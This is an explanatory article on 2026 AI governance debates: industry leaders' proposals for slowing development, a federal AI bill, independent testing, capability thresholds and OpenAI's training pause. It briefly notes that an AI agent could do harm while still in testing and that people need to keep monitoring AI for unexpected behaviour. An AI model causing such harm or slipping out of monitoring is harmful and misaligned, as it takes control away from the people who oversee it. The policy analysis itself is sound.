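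TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Altman has also said the world would be better off with several competing AI efforts. Competition would help against the second of his dangers but could worsen the first, unless somebody could stop a reckless competitor. It also suits OpenAI, which would lose a great deal if governments chose a single project and gave it to someone else. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's argument, although his company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

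The two governments best able to enforce a slowdown were much less interested. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to protect an American monopoly. The United States and China did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps each government learn about the other's accidents but doesn't give either the power to prevent them.

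### What the companies proposed next

By late October, Anthropic had filed the documents for its share sale, and a draft AI bill it had written was leaking into public debate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the draft would override much of state law, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he judged it not clearly better than no bill. If Congress overrode the states, it would remove dozens of separate bodies that might be the first to notice a problem or act on it.

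Amodei took a different position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He called for risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI's ability to improve itself without people, and a slower pace overall. The government could block a dangerous model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its sale, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Control before release matters because an AI agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

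A government with this power could block a product without making one itself, as a drug regulator can, but it would still depend on other people's judgment. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that many of the likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, which by then had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Even honest evaluators might miss the same dangers as the company's staff if they had the same training and assumptions.

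In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts they would bind a company determined to evade them. A firm could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. A pause that every country joined would remove only the first reason, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one.

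Anthropic also took some steps alone. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. These steps show that a company can wait, at least briefly, while its rivals continue. But six weeks is much shorter than the one or two extra years Amodei had hoped for.

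On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

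A general limit on ability is useful because it requires developers to stop and check even if no one has a particular disaster in mind. A rule about biological weapons, by contrast, applies only to a harm that someone has already imagined. But it is hard to know what to check. OpenAI suggests focusing first on whether people can still monitor the AI, which would help them notice some unexpected behaviour but not every effect on society.

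OpenAI also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up people's control over their future, and wants every leading developer to make the same commitment. If only some of them did, the developer least willing to stop would decide whether superintelligence was built.
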